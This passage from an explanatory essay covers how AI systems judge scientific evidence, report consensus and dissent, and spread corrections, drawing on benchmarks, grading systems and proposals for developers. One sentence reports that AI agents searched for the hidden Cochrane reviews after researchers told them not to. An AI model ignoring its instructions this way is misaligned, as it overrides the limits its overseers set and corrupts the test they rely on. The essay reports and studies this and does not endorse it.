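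Other fields have fewer decisive tests. Nutrition researchers can rarely control what thousands of people eat for twenty years. Historians can't test whether a war would have started without a particular alliance. Economists sometimes find two similar regions where only one changed a law, but they often disagree about whether the regions were similar enough. An AI system working on such questions has to rely mainly on what people have already published, including their mistakes.

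AI could still help before anyone runs a trial by identifying official advice that lacks good evidence, such as the 1998 advice on peanuts. To do this, AI systems must judge a body of research well.

### Drawing conclusions from studies

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Princeton, tested this ability in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They wrote more than 9,000 questions based on Cochrane's systematic reviews of medical research. For the main test, they chose 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The AI systems could search the web, but a filter hid the review behind each question and anything published after it.

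The researchers split each AI-written conclusion into single facts and compared them with the review. They gave two scores and then combined them:

- **Precision:** the share of the AI's facts that the review supports, multiplied by the share that it doesn't contradict.
- **Recall:** the share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the AI's answer covers.
- **F1:** the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

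Suppose an answer contains ten facts, and the review supports six of them and contradicts one. The answer also covers two of the five facts in the review's conclusion. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.46. With the filter on, no system had an average F1 that high. The best of the original eight averaged 0.337, and a newer model, GPT-6.1-sol, averaged 0.411.

The main problem was usually in combining the evidence, not in finding the studies. The researchers examined 20 logs in detail, and the system had gone wrong at that stage in 18 of them. Some answers overstated findings that the studies reported as very uncertain, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources.

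These scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because a true statement counts against a system if the review doesn't mention it. The facts are also hard to judge, and two doctors who assessed a sample for precision agreed only 69 per cent of the time. The test also treats Cochrane as correct. Even so, a model that invents effect sizes is unlikely to be a reliable critic of the experts.

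The systems did much better without the filter, when they could find the expert review, and the best score rose from 0.337 to 0.508. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* reports that agents searched for the Cochrane articles even after the researchers had told them not to. Searching for the review would be sensible when helping an ordinary user, but the answer then depends on experts having already done the work.

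### Looking for errors in published papers

A more modest way to correct the record is to have AI check papers one at a time. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 per cent of them. Only 6 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a researcher would have had to check about 16 reports to find one. Some of the other reports may have identified real errors that nobody had listed.

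Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025) got better results in *To Err Is Human* with a checker based on GPT-5, which looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as errors in formulas, calculations and tables. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. This figure doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. Most of the mistakes it found were minor.

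The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second counted any real mistake as a success. Both studies used models from 2025, so their results probably understate what current models can do. But even a perfect checker of formulas and tables would miss many of the errors that matter most for a field. The problem with Palmer's study of stomach bacteria was his staining method, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it.

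### From the research system to the chatbot

A company can run a system that overturns an expert belief while its public chatbot repeats that belief, and both may use the same model. Astra found the physicists' mistakes because the researchers gave it a precise problem, tools and time to calculate. Someone who asks a chatbot a quick question about the same subject may just get the published answer.

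Without search, a chatbot whose training data ended in September 2026 will still answer that the matrix exponent is unknown. Such a model can also misreport people's views. In *Modern LLMs Don’t Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them*, N8 Programs (2026) asked leading models, without search, how two well-known writers on AI risk believe people should treat current AI systems. Most gave similar, incorrect answers.

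Retrieval can close this gap only if the system uses what it finds. Jung and colleagues put their 268 questions to three public tools without hiding the Cochrane reviews. At least one statement contradicted the review in 56 per cent of conclusions from Google AI Overviews, 59 per cent from Google AI Mode and 51 per cent from OpenEvidence, a service for doctors. Most of these reviews probably didn't overturn an accepted view, so this doesn't directly test how quickly corrections spread. But it does show that publishing a careful conclusion online isn't enough to ensure that AI tools report it accurately.

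Mathematical corrections should be easier for AI systems to adopt than medical ones. Millions of older pages may still describe the matrix exponent as unknown, but a developer can run the proof checker and safely ignore them. No program can verify a medical claim that way. If a research system had reported in 2005 that no trial supported keeping peanuts from infants, its report would have conflicted with the Department of Health's advice and almost everything else written for parents. A cautious developer would probably have had a chatbot follow the department until the advice changed in 2009.

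## How can an answer convey both the consensus and the dissent?

A developer who has a chatbot follow the official advice must still decide what else the answer should include. There are at least four designs:

1. **Verdict only:** the answer states the consensus.
2. **Graded verdict:** it also says how strong the evidence is and how widely experts agree.
3. **Verdict with dissent:** it adds the best-supported minority view and the finding that would vindicate it.
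4. **Evidence only:** it summarises the studies and leaves the conclusion to the reader.

The best design depends partly on whether the dissenters are right, which nobody can be sure of at the time. The sample answers below cover one question on which dissenters were right and another on which they are wrong.

### Whether to keep peanuts from a baby, in 2012

By 2012, British and American authorities no longer told parents to avoid peanuts, but they didn't yet recommend introducing them early. The LEAP trial was still running. A chatbot could have told a parent:

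- **Verdict only:** "You don't need to keep peanut from your baby, but talk to your doctor first if your baby has eczema or a food allergy."
- **Graded verdict:** "You don't need to keep peanut from your baby, but talk to your doctor first if your baby has eczema or a food allergy. Health agencies used to advise waiting, and dropped that advice because nobody had shown that it worked. The evidence is still thin, so the advice may change."
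- **Verdict with dissent:** "You don't need to keep peanut from your baby, but talk to your doctor first if your baby has eczema or a food allergy. The evidence is thin. Some allergy researchers think that eating peanut early prevents the allergy, which is about ten times rarer among Jewish children in Israel, who often eat it as babies, than among those in Britain. A trial of 640 infants is testing this. If they are right, fewer of the children who eat peanut will be allergic at age five."
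- **Evidence only:** "Peanut allergy is about ten times rarer among Jewish children in Israel, who often eat peanut as babies, than among those in Britain. The two groups also differ in other ways. No trial has shown that avoiding peanut prevents the allergy. A trial of early feeding is under way."

The verdict alone was accurate, but it gave parents no reason to start early. From the graded verdict, they could learn that the advice might change, but not in which direction. Only the answer with the dissent gave them both a clear recommendation and a reason to ask a doctor about starting early. LEAP's results suggest that if a hundred families with high-risk infants had acted on the dissent, about 14 children would have avoided the allergy. The evidence-only answer contained the same facts, but parents had to decide for themselves how much a comparison between two countries proves.

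### Whether vaccines cause autism, now

- **Verdict only:** "No, vaccines do not cause autism."
- **Graded verdict:** "No. More than 40 high-quality studies in seven countries have found no link, and specialists overwhelmingly agree. The evidence is most direct for the MMR vaccine."
- **Verdict with dissent:** "No. More than 40 high-quality studies have found no link. The CDC's website has called the question open because researchers haven't tested every infant vaccine separately, but they have tested the suspected ingredients and found no link there either. Large studies that found more autism among vaccinated children, and that other teams could repeat, would change this answer."
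- **Evidence only:** "A Danish study of about 657,000 children found autism slightly less common among those who had received the MMR vaccine. Another, of more than 1.2 million, found no association with aluminium in vaccines. Researchers have not studied every infant vaccine separately."

The graded verdict probably serves most parents best here. The answer with the dissent is better for someone who has already read the CDC's page, because it addresses the page's argument. The evidence-only answer is the worst of the four. Every sentence in it is true, but it ends on a gap in the research, which a worried parent may take as the main point.

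The two questions also differ in how much harm could come from acting on a mistaken minority view. Giving a baby peanut a few months early, with a doctor's advice, does little harm even if it doesn't prevent an allergy, but refusing vaccines leaves a child exposed to measles. The case for including a dissenting view is therefore stronger when acting on it carries little risk. When acting on it is dangerous, the answer can still report the view if it also includes advice on what to do in the meantime. In 1985, for example, a chatbot could have mentioned the bacterial theory of ulcers and still recommended acid-lowering drugs until trials had tested antibiotics.

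### What readers make of agreement and disagreement

Experiments on climate change and other disputed subjects show that telling people how far experts agree strengthens their belief in the scientific claim, but only modestly. In 2022 a team led by Aart van Stekelenburg combined 43 experiments on such messages. A single message raised people's estimates of expert agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the claim by only 0.12. The average person who saw a message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 71 per cent of those who hadn't, but held a stronger belief than only about 55 per cent of them.

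Even a small change in belief can affect behaviour. When Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues surveyed almost 10,000 Czech doctors in 2021, about 90 per cent said they trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, but most of the public thought only about half did. The researchers gave the true figure to some of the 2,101 participants in a study. The vaccination rate in that group was about 4 percentage points higher, and the difference lasted for at least nine months. Because the message worked by correcting a mistake about what doctors think, it would presumably also have worked if the doctors had been wrong about the vaccines.

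Adding the dissent can undo some of this. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler reported in 2016, people saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling near-unanimous issues from divided ones, even though they had also seen the full count. In a 2013 experiment by Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, people read a news article that balanced claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism. The article made them less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

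So an answer that includes a dissenting view can create false balance even if it gives accurate numbers. But the articles and comments in these experiments gave the two sides similar space. A chatbot that states a clear verdict and then gives the minority view one sentence may mislead readers less. Megan Imundo and David Rapp found that stating where most experts stand reduced the effect of falsely balanced articles about climate change, which suggests that the wording around the dissent matters.

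### Grading evidence and agreement separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors grade the evidence for a claim separately from the agreement about it. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Authors rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then combine these grades into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report only the two grades. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact.

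Keeping the grades apart is useful because experts can agree on something for which they have little evidence. With hindsight, earlier cases might have received these grades:

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Acid and stress are the root cause of ulcers (1980) | Limited | High |
| Infants at risk should avoid peanuts (2000) | Limited | Medium |
| COVID-19 is not airborne (April 2020) | Limited | Low |
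| HIV causes AIDS (2000) | Robust | High |
| Vaccines do not cause autism (2026) | Robust | High |

A chatbot that reported only agreement would have described the causes of ulcers and AIDS the same way. The evidence grade distinguishes the two, but specialists assign that grade too, and ulcer specialists in 1980 would probably have rated their evidence on acid as robust. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion. They also ask for a "traceable account" of how the authors reached each grade, which outsiders can challenge.

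Medical guideline writers often use a system called GRADE, which Guyatt outlines in *Core GRADE 1* (2025). It rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies;
- imprecise results;
- results that conflict with each other;
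- evidence about different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question;
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished.

They can also raise the rating, for instance when a well-run observational study finds a very large effect.

According to *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, the wording depends on how certain the evidence is: a treatment "reduces" a risk if certainty is high, "probably" reduces it if certainty is moderate, and "may" reduce it if certainty is low. At the lowest level, the effects are "very uncertain". A chatbot could use these phrases without making its answers much longer. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) add that guideline writers should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. By that standard, the 1998 advice to avoid peanuts should have been conditional at most, because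 no trial supported it.

GRADE doesn't count how many experts agree, so a consensus can't raise a rating by itself. However, its wording can make a well-supported answer sound doubtful. Cochrane's 2021 review of the MMR vaccine rated the evidence that the vaccine doesn't cause autism as moderate, since researchers can't ethically run a trial that withholds it from children. A chatbot that applied GRADE's standard wording would tell a parent that the vaccine "probably" doesn't cause autism. That is weaker than the evidence as a whole justifies, and campaigners could quote it. The IPCC avoids this problem by letting its writers state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

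Cochrane also publishes summaries for the public that come close to the evidence-only design. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models* explains that these summaries state how certain the evidence is but shouldn't recommend a treatment. They still give a main message about what the treatment does. A chatbot could likewise give a verdict on the facts and leave the decision to the user.

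### What a model would have to know

A figure for expert agreement depends on which experts are surveyed. In April 2020, a survey of infection-control doctors would probably have found strong agreement that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets, while a survey of aerosol scientists would have found the opposite. Before reporting what "most experts" think, a model therefore needs information on who answered, when, and whether they study the question themselves. Many questions have never been surveyed, so the model has to infer agreement from guidelines and review articles, which may lag behind what specialists think.

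It also needs to know how many independent studies support a claim. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. In one example, two papers about the migraine drug erenumab came from a single trial, and a third came from a separate trial. GPT-5.5 picked out the separate trial every time the researchers asked. But when they asked it to assess the evidence as a whole, it treated the second paper from the first trial as independent support in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs.

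In two further cases, the researchers labelled the trials and told the model to group papers by trial. The error then fell from four attempts in five to none, and the model still gave credit to the trial that was independent. These cases are too few to show how common the error is. But the remedy takes little effort, and the error is serious for a graded answer, because six papers from a single trial could make limited evidence look robust.

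Models also need to judge the quality of each study, and some do this better than others. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models with human experts on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer in people. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano gave answers that were statistically indistinguishable from the experts', but two Gemini models too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The models were weakest at judging methods and at spotting contradictions within a paper. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, models' overall ratings of how far flaws might have biased a trial matched Cochrane's in only 57.5 to 70 per cent of cases, though human reviewers often differ on these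 ratings too.

Models also often fail to reproduce the confidence levels that experts assign. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, removed the confidence labels from 300 statements in IPCC reports and asked models to restore them. Random guessing among the four labels would be right 25 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 36.2 per cent for three people who weren't climate experts. Most models were overconfident, especially about statements that the IPCC had labelled low or medium confidence. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash a little more time to reason helped, but giving it longer still made it less accurate and more overconfident.

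With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to evidence. But the IPCC reports and their labels are online, and the researchers don't describe any step to keep the search from finding them, so the model may have copied the labels. Copying a label is useful for questions about climate change but not for questions that no panel has graded.

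Models have the most difficulty establishing why dissenters disagree. Dissenters may have new data, interpret the same data differently, come from another field, or have a financial interest. The aerosol scientists' expertise was a good reason to listen to them in 2020, but a model that only counted how many experts held each view would have reported them as a minority without mentioning that expertise.

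### Cautious studies and confident summaries

Even if a model finds the right studies, it may lose their caveats when it summarises them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader:

- dropping the numbers or limits on whom a finding applies to;
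- turning the past tense of a result into the present tense of a general truth;
- turning a finding into a recommendation.

For example, a trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of this kind. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained them much more often, and an instruction to avoid inaccuracies usually made matters worse:

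| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained broad claims, twice the number of abstracts that did, so the result isn't strong evidence that the summaries were faithful. In a separate test on full articles, the odds of a broad claim were almost five times higher in the models' summaries than in those medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*.

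Some of these changes are harmless, since writing that a drug "works" instead of "worked" doesn't mislead anyone if the result is solid. The researchers didn't check whether the broader claims were justified, and the models date from early 2025 or before. But a model that habitually drops the limits on findings will tend to make answers in the graded and evidence-only designs sound more certain than the studies themselves.

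In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely research findings applied and how credible they were, and asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions. Some findings were stated in the present tense without qualification, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated these statements as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. So even if a chatbot copies such a sentence exactly, a parent may think it applies to everyone, while a scientist would take it to apply to the patients studied.

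Models may also get a distorted view of a paper because paywalls often limit them to the abstract. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an open OpenAI model rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 papers stated the main result. In six of the eight journals, covering subjects from healthcare to electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain their doubts. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little. All the journals came from one publisher, but the result suggests that a chatbot should read the full text before judging how certain a finding is.

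Giving a model more to read doesn't guarantee that it will be more cautious, though. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) gave models the same studies that human reviewers had used. The models were overconfident, and none of them showed the reviewers' scepticism towards poor-quality findings.

### How users respond when an AI expresses doubt

Users pay attention when an AI system expresses doubt, at least when the wording makes it obvious. In 2024 a team led by Sunnie Kim had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more answers right, because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant.

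This is a problem for the graded verdict, because phrases such as "the evidence is limited" are also impersonal. But switching to "I'm not sure" would often be misleading, because it expresses a chatbot's doubt about its own answer rather than the field's doubt about the question. In September 2026, for example, a chatbot could have been quite sure that nobody knew the exponent of matrix multiplication. A good answer keeps the two kinds of doubt separate.

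Stating uncertainty precisely may also reduce trust less than stating it vaguely. In experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, a numerical range around a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while a verbal statement that it was uncertain lowered trust more. "Between 10 and 20 in every 100 children" may therefore be better than "estimates vary".

### What the longer answers cost

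The sample answer on peanuts that includes the dissent is more than three times as long as the verdict alone. Many people will read only the first sentence, so the verdict has to come first and the dissent may go unread. Length can also mislead. A team led by Mark Steyvers found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A developer could offer a short answer with a link to the dissent, but people who don't suspect a dispute have little reason to open it.

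In an emergency, extra detail can be dangerous. If a child is struggling to breathe after eating peanut, the parent needs to know to use an adrenaline injector if they have one and call an ambulance, and any comparison of British and Israeli diets can come later. The same applies, less strongly, to public emergencies such as epidemics, when people need to know what to do today. But leaving out uncertainty for that reason is also risky. In the COVID-19 case, a short remark that the virus might also spread through the air would have given people a reason to open a window.

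Reserving space in answers for the minority view would also attract people who want to fill it. The tobacco industry paid for research and publicity that kept the harm of smoking looking uncertain, and the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Some of the scientists the industry supported had good credentials. A group with money could do the same today by funding papers, founding an institute with an official-sounding name and waiting for chatbots to cite it as the leading dissenter.

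Requiring a dissenting view to come with a test it could fail would exclude some of these groups. Marshall's theory would have qualified in 1985, but Duesberg's had failed its tests by the late 1990s. The complaint that no study has ruled out a link between vaccines and autism doesn't qualify, because no possible result could satisfy it. A well-advised group could still propose a test that takes twenty years, and have its view included in answers until the results arrive. Developers could also require some positive evidence, such as the tenfold difference in peanut allergy, and leave out dissent when no dissenting view has any.

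## What could developers and institutions change beyond the single answer?

Careful wording can't add an objection that is missing from the model's sources, or stop a hundred review articles from repeating the same untested advice. Fixing those problems requires changing which models people use, what the models learn from, and how quickly corrections reach them.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) takes this wider view. Its 30 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Costello, Hackenburg and Pelrine, who worked on the persuasion experiments. They describe three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs: by persuading people, by doing their thinking for them, and through feedback loops that narrow what people and AI systems draw on. They recommend changes to the design of AI systems, how people interact with them, institutions,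 and wider incentives. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, though not by default.

Yang and colleagues say that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for persuasion, because the WildChat results were mixed and most model families' answers have become more diverse. So it makes sense to start with remedies that would help even if the loops turn out to be weak.

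### Keep many different models in use

Variety among models would weaken the second step of the critics' argument, that a few models which err alike serve very many people. It might also help with the fourth, the return of AI-written text to the sources, because different models could restore what others have lost. Hodel and West tested this second effect with small language models:

1. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its share.
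2. Each copy wrote continuations of passages from its share.
3. They pooled and shuffled the new text, then dealt it out equally as training material for the next round.

In each of ten rounds, they measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text that they had set aside.

A single model had the best average over the first two or three rounds, because it had learned from all the text, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, a group of four did best. So more variety doesn't always help, and the best amount depends on how long the models keep learning from each other and on their size. With models almost three times as large, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds.

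Hodel and West suggest that a model gains little from training on its own output but may gain something new from another model's. Adding more models trained on similar text didn't prevent the deterioration. Combining two models from different families worked better than combining two from the same family. Ten companies selling nearly identical chatbots would therefore provide little protection.

These models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and predicting Wikipedia text is a poor test of whether a minority view survives. In the main experiment, AI text completely replaced human text after the first round, which real developers avoid. Mixing in 10 per cent human text shrank the gap between one model and many, but hardly changed the best number of models.

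Hodel and West propose that developers first disclose more about their systems' goals and training data. The next step would be to monitor how similar the models are, as an early warning. Finally, governments could subsidise models that draw on less common data, or limit the dominance of any one model. They cite the tax exemption for American credit unions as a precedent.

Journals and funders that use AI reviewers can make the reviews more independent without waiting for a subsidy. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's. A more varied panel may be less accurate, however. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate than a more varied panel that included small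 models.

### Train models to fail in different places

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study mathematically whether developers who share one dataset can still produce models that rarely all fail together. They find that, for models that sort cases into two classes, this depends on why the models fail.

One cause is missing data. If one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease, a shared dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with that form, and every model trained on it is then likely to miss such patients. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 patients, and 0.01 per cent takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid needing the extra data.

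The other cause is chance during training. Many training methods involve random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce models that disagree. If most runs get a case right, several runs will seldom all get it wrong. Suppose a single run misclassifies a case with probability *q*, which must be below one half. Suppose also that, with the same random choices, runs on two different samples of data would classify the case differently with probability at most *ρ*. The chance that *k* runs on one sample all fail is then at most

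(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples. If *q* is 5 per cent and *ρ* is 1 per cent, three runs all fail at most 0.8 per cent of the time, for at least 90 per cent of samples.

Developers can also split the data and train each model on a separate part. The models' errors are then independent, but each model learns from less data and so tends to be less accurate. Cohen and colleagues think splitting is usually the more practical method, because making training stable enough for the formula to be useful takes a lot of data.

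Neither method does much about expert errors. If developers in 1980 had trained 16 models on separate parts of the research on ulcers, all 16 would have given acid as the cause, because nearly all the papers did. The theory also assumes that the training examples are labeled correctly, but an expert error is a wrong label that appears in every part of the data. Cohen and colleagues leave text-generating models to future work. Their result suggests that developers who want independence from expert opinion need information that didn't pass through it, such as patient records or raw trial data.

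### Search more widely

Retrieval could affect the first step, in which models answer contested questions with the consensus or institutional position. A developer can change which documents the search favours without retraining the model. In Wright's study, models made a wider range of claims when they used retrieval, but the added claims did not necessarily include well-supported dissent.

Restricting a system to a few trusted documents can leave many questions unanswered. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) describes AVA-AI, which answers questions from a curated collection of reports and has more than 2,200 professional users in 116 countries. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined to answer 40 to 70 per cent of the time. Users thought these refusals showed that the system was weak, but they were meant to show that evidence was missing.

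Developers could have models search more fields and countries while keeping the same standard of quality. The standard matters because ten papers from a fringe physics website were enough for Collins's team to make a chatbot reject mainstream findings. In April 2020, a search that covered aerosol science as well as infection control would have found the dispute about airborne transmission in respectable journals. In the mid-2000s, a search to answer a British parent's question about peanuts could have found information on Israeli feeding habits. This approach still relies on the model to judge studies from unfamiliar fields, which current models do unevenly.

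### Mark what machines wrote

Marking AI-written text addresses the fourth step. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December. Anthropic signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to complying with the law. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will apply the marks outside Europe too.

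Claude's text watermark slightly influences which word the model chooses when several would be suitable. This leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers can't, and it involves no hidden characters. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, explains that the mark can't be traced to a person or conversation, and that other companies that signed the code will use their own watermarks. Critics object that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replies that only very short texts suffer. The code doesn't require watermarks in free-form text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

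In principle, a developer could run detection software over new web pages and give marked text less weight in training. It would need its rivals' detectors as well as its own. In August, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* reported that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools, and Ball wrote in October that most people couldn't access the detectors.

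A bigger problem is that the marks identify wording rather than claims. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. Most new biomedical papers already show signs of AI help. If watermarks become equally common, a developer who discarded marked text would lose most new research, especially research from countries where few people are native English speakers. Meanwhile, a writer who puts a chatbot's claim in their own words leaves no mark.

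Visible labels will miss much of this text too. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty to disclose AI-generated text generally covers only published text that informs the public about certain topics of public interest. It does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

AI systems would weigh evidence better if they counted it by origin rather than by author. Review articles that only repeat the same official advice would then count as one source, whether people or chatbots wrote them. The experiment by Krishna and colleagues suggests that a model can do this for medical trials if it is given labels for the trials and told to group papers by them. Someone has to supply the labels, though, and much of the web cites no source. The problem may grow as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, publish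 and read text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that they could contaminate the primary sources that people and other agents rely on.

### Discount feedback that the model has shaped

User ratings raise the same problem of double counting. In the lock-in model, false confidence grows because the AI treats beliefs it helped form as new evidence. A developer could reduce this by asking a random sample of users for their views before showing them an answer.

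Suppose 70 per cent of people who have read a chatbot's advice to avoid peanuts agree with it, compared with 40 per cent of similar people who haven't read it. The developer should use only the second group's answers as feedback, since the 30-point difference reflects the chatbot's own influence. This leaves far less feedback, and some of the influence remains, because people who never use the chatbot may have read an article based on it. Even without that influence, feedback only measures what people believe about peanuts, so the developer would still need a trial to find out whether they are right.

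### Update answers when the evidence changes

Developers could attack the fifth step, that mistaken views last longer, by deciding in advance which events should make them revisit an answer. A system of revision triggers might work like this:

1. The developer records which studies and guidelines each common answer depends on.
2. Software watches for new trial results, retractions and changes to guidelines.
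3. When one of these appears, reviewers reassess every answer that depends on it.
4. The developer asks the public chatbot ordinary questions to check that it gives the new answer.

The last check is needed because a correction can be online without reaching users. In the tests by Jung's team, Google AI Overviews often contradicted Cochrane reviews that were already published.

If new trial results had triggered a review, the peanut advice would have been reconsidered in 2015, when LEAP came out, two years before the US national guidelines recommended early feeding. Medicine has some experience with such rapid updates. An Australian taskforce revised its treatment guidelines every week during the COVID-19 pandemic, but that took panels of specialists working on a single disease.

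The trigger should start a review, and the answer should stay the same until the review is finished. If the trigger changed the answer directly, chatbots would have adopted the CDC's new statement on autism within hours. Individual trials can mislead too, which is why Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked apparent medical reversals against systematic reviews.

Reviewers also need to know how much new evidence changes a model's answers. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) treats a model's belief in a scientific claim as a probability and measures how evidence shifts it. The researchers trained only one family of models, Qwen3, at one size. They suggest the same method could measure how much a model responds to authors' affiliations or conflicts of interest, which would help developers check whether the data or its source changed the model's answer.

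Triggers respond only to existing research, and in 1980 there was no trial of antibiotics for ulcers to set one off. A more sensitive system might have reacted to Marshall and Warren's paper in 1984, but it would also have reacted to many small studies that led to nothing useful.

### Let outsiders measure the effects

The least certain part of the critics' case is the third step, that users adopt the answers and dissenters stop being heard. Companies could help settle this by letting independent researchers run randomised trials in their products. For example, a chatbot could give half of the consenting users only the answer and the other half the answer with the leading objection to it. A month later, researchers would ask both groups what they believed and whether they knew of anyone who disagreed.

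Such trials could detect effects that laboratory studies miss. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 52 per cent, researchers need about 10,000 people in each group. That many people are hard for a university to recruit, but they are a tiny share of the users of a product that has hundreds of millions. For ethical reasons, researchers couldn't give anyone advice they believed to be wrong, and could vary only how much of the dispute people see.

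Meta set a precedent for outside tests of chatbots in 2020, when it let academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported from one of these experiments that showing people posts in date order for three months hardly changed their political attitudes. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later found that Meta had made emergency changes to its ordinary ranking during the study, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. Researchers who test a chatbot would therefore need a record of every change to the model.

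*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends building independent capacity to evaluate AI systems and protecting people who report problems in good faith. It also favours tiered disclosure, which could let vetted researchers see data that a company won't publish. The EU's AI Office took a small step in this direction in July when, Uuk reports, it explained to companies how analysing the use of their models can form part of the monitoring expected after release. However, that monitoring is for systemic risks, and the companies do it themselves.

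Without anyone's permission, outsiders could ask the main chatbots the same contested questions every month, in ordinary words, and publish which positions the answers mention. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that evaluations should report disagreement and abstention instead of erasing them, and should disclose their prompts and scoring rules. Developers could tune their models to questions they had seen, so the outsiders would have to keep some questions secret.

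### Where the remedies conflict

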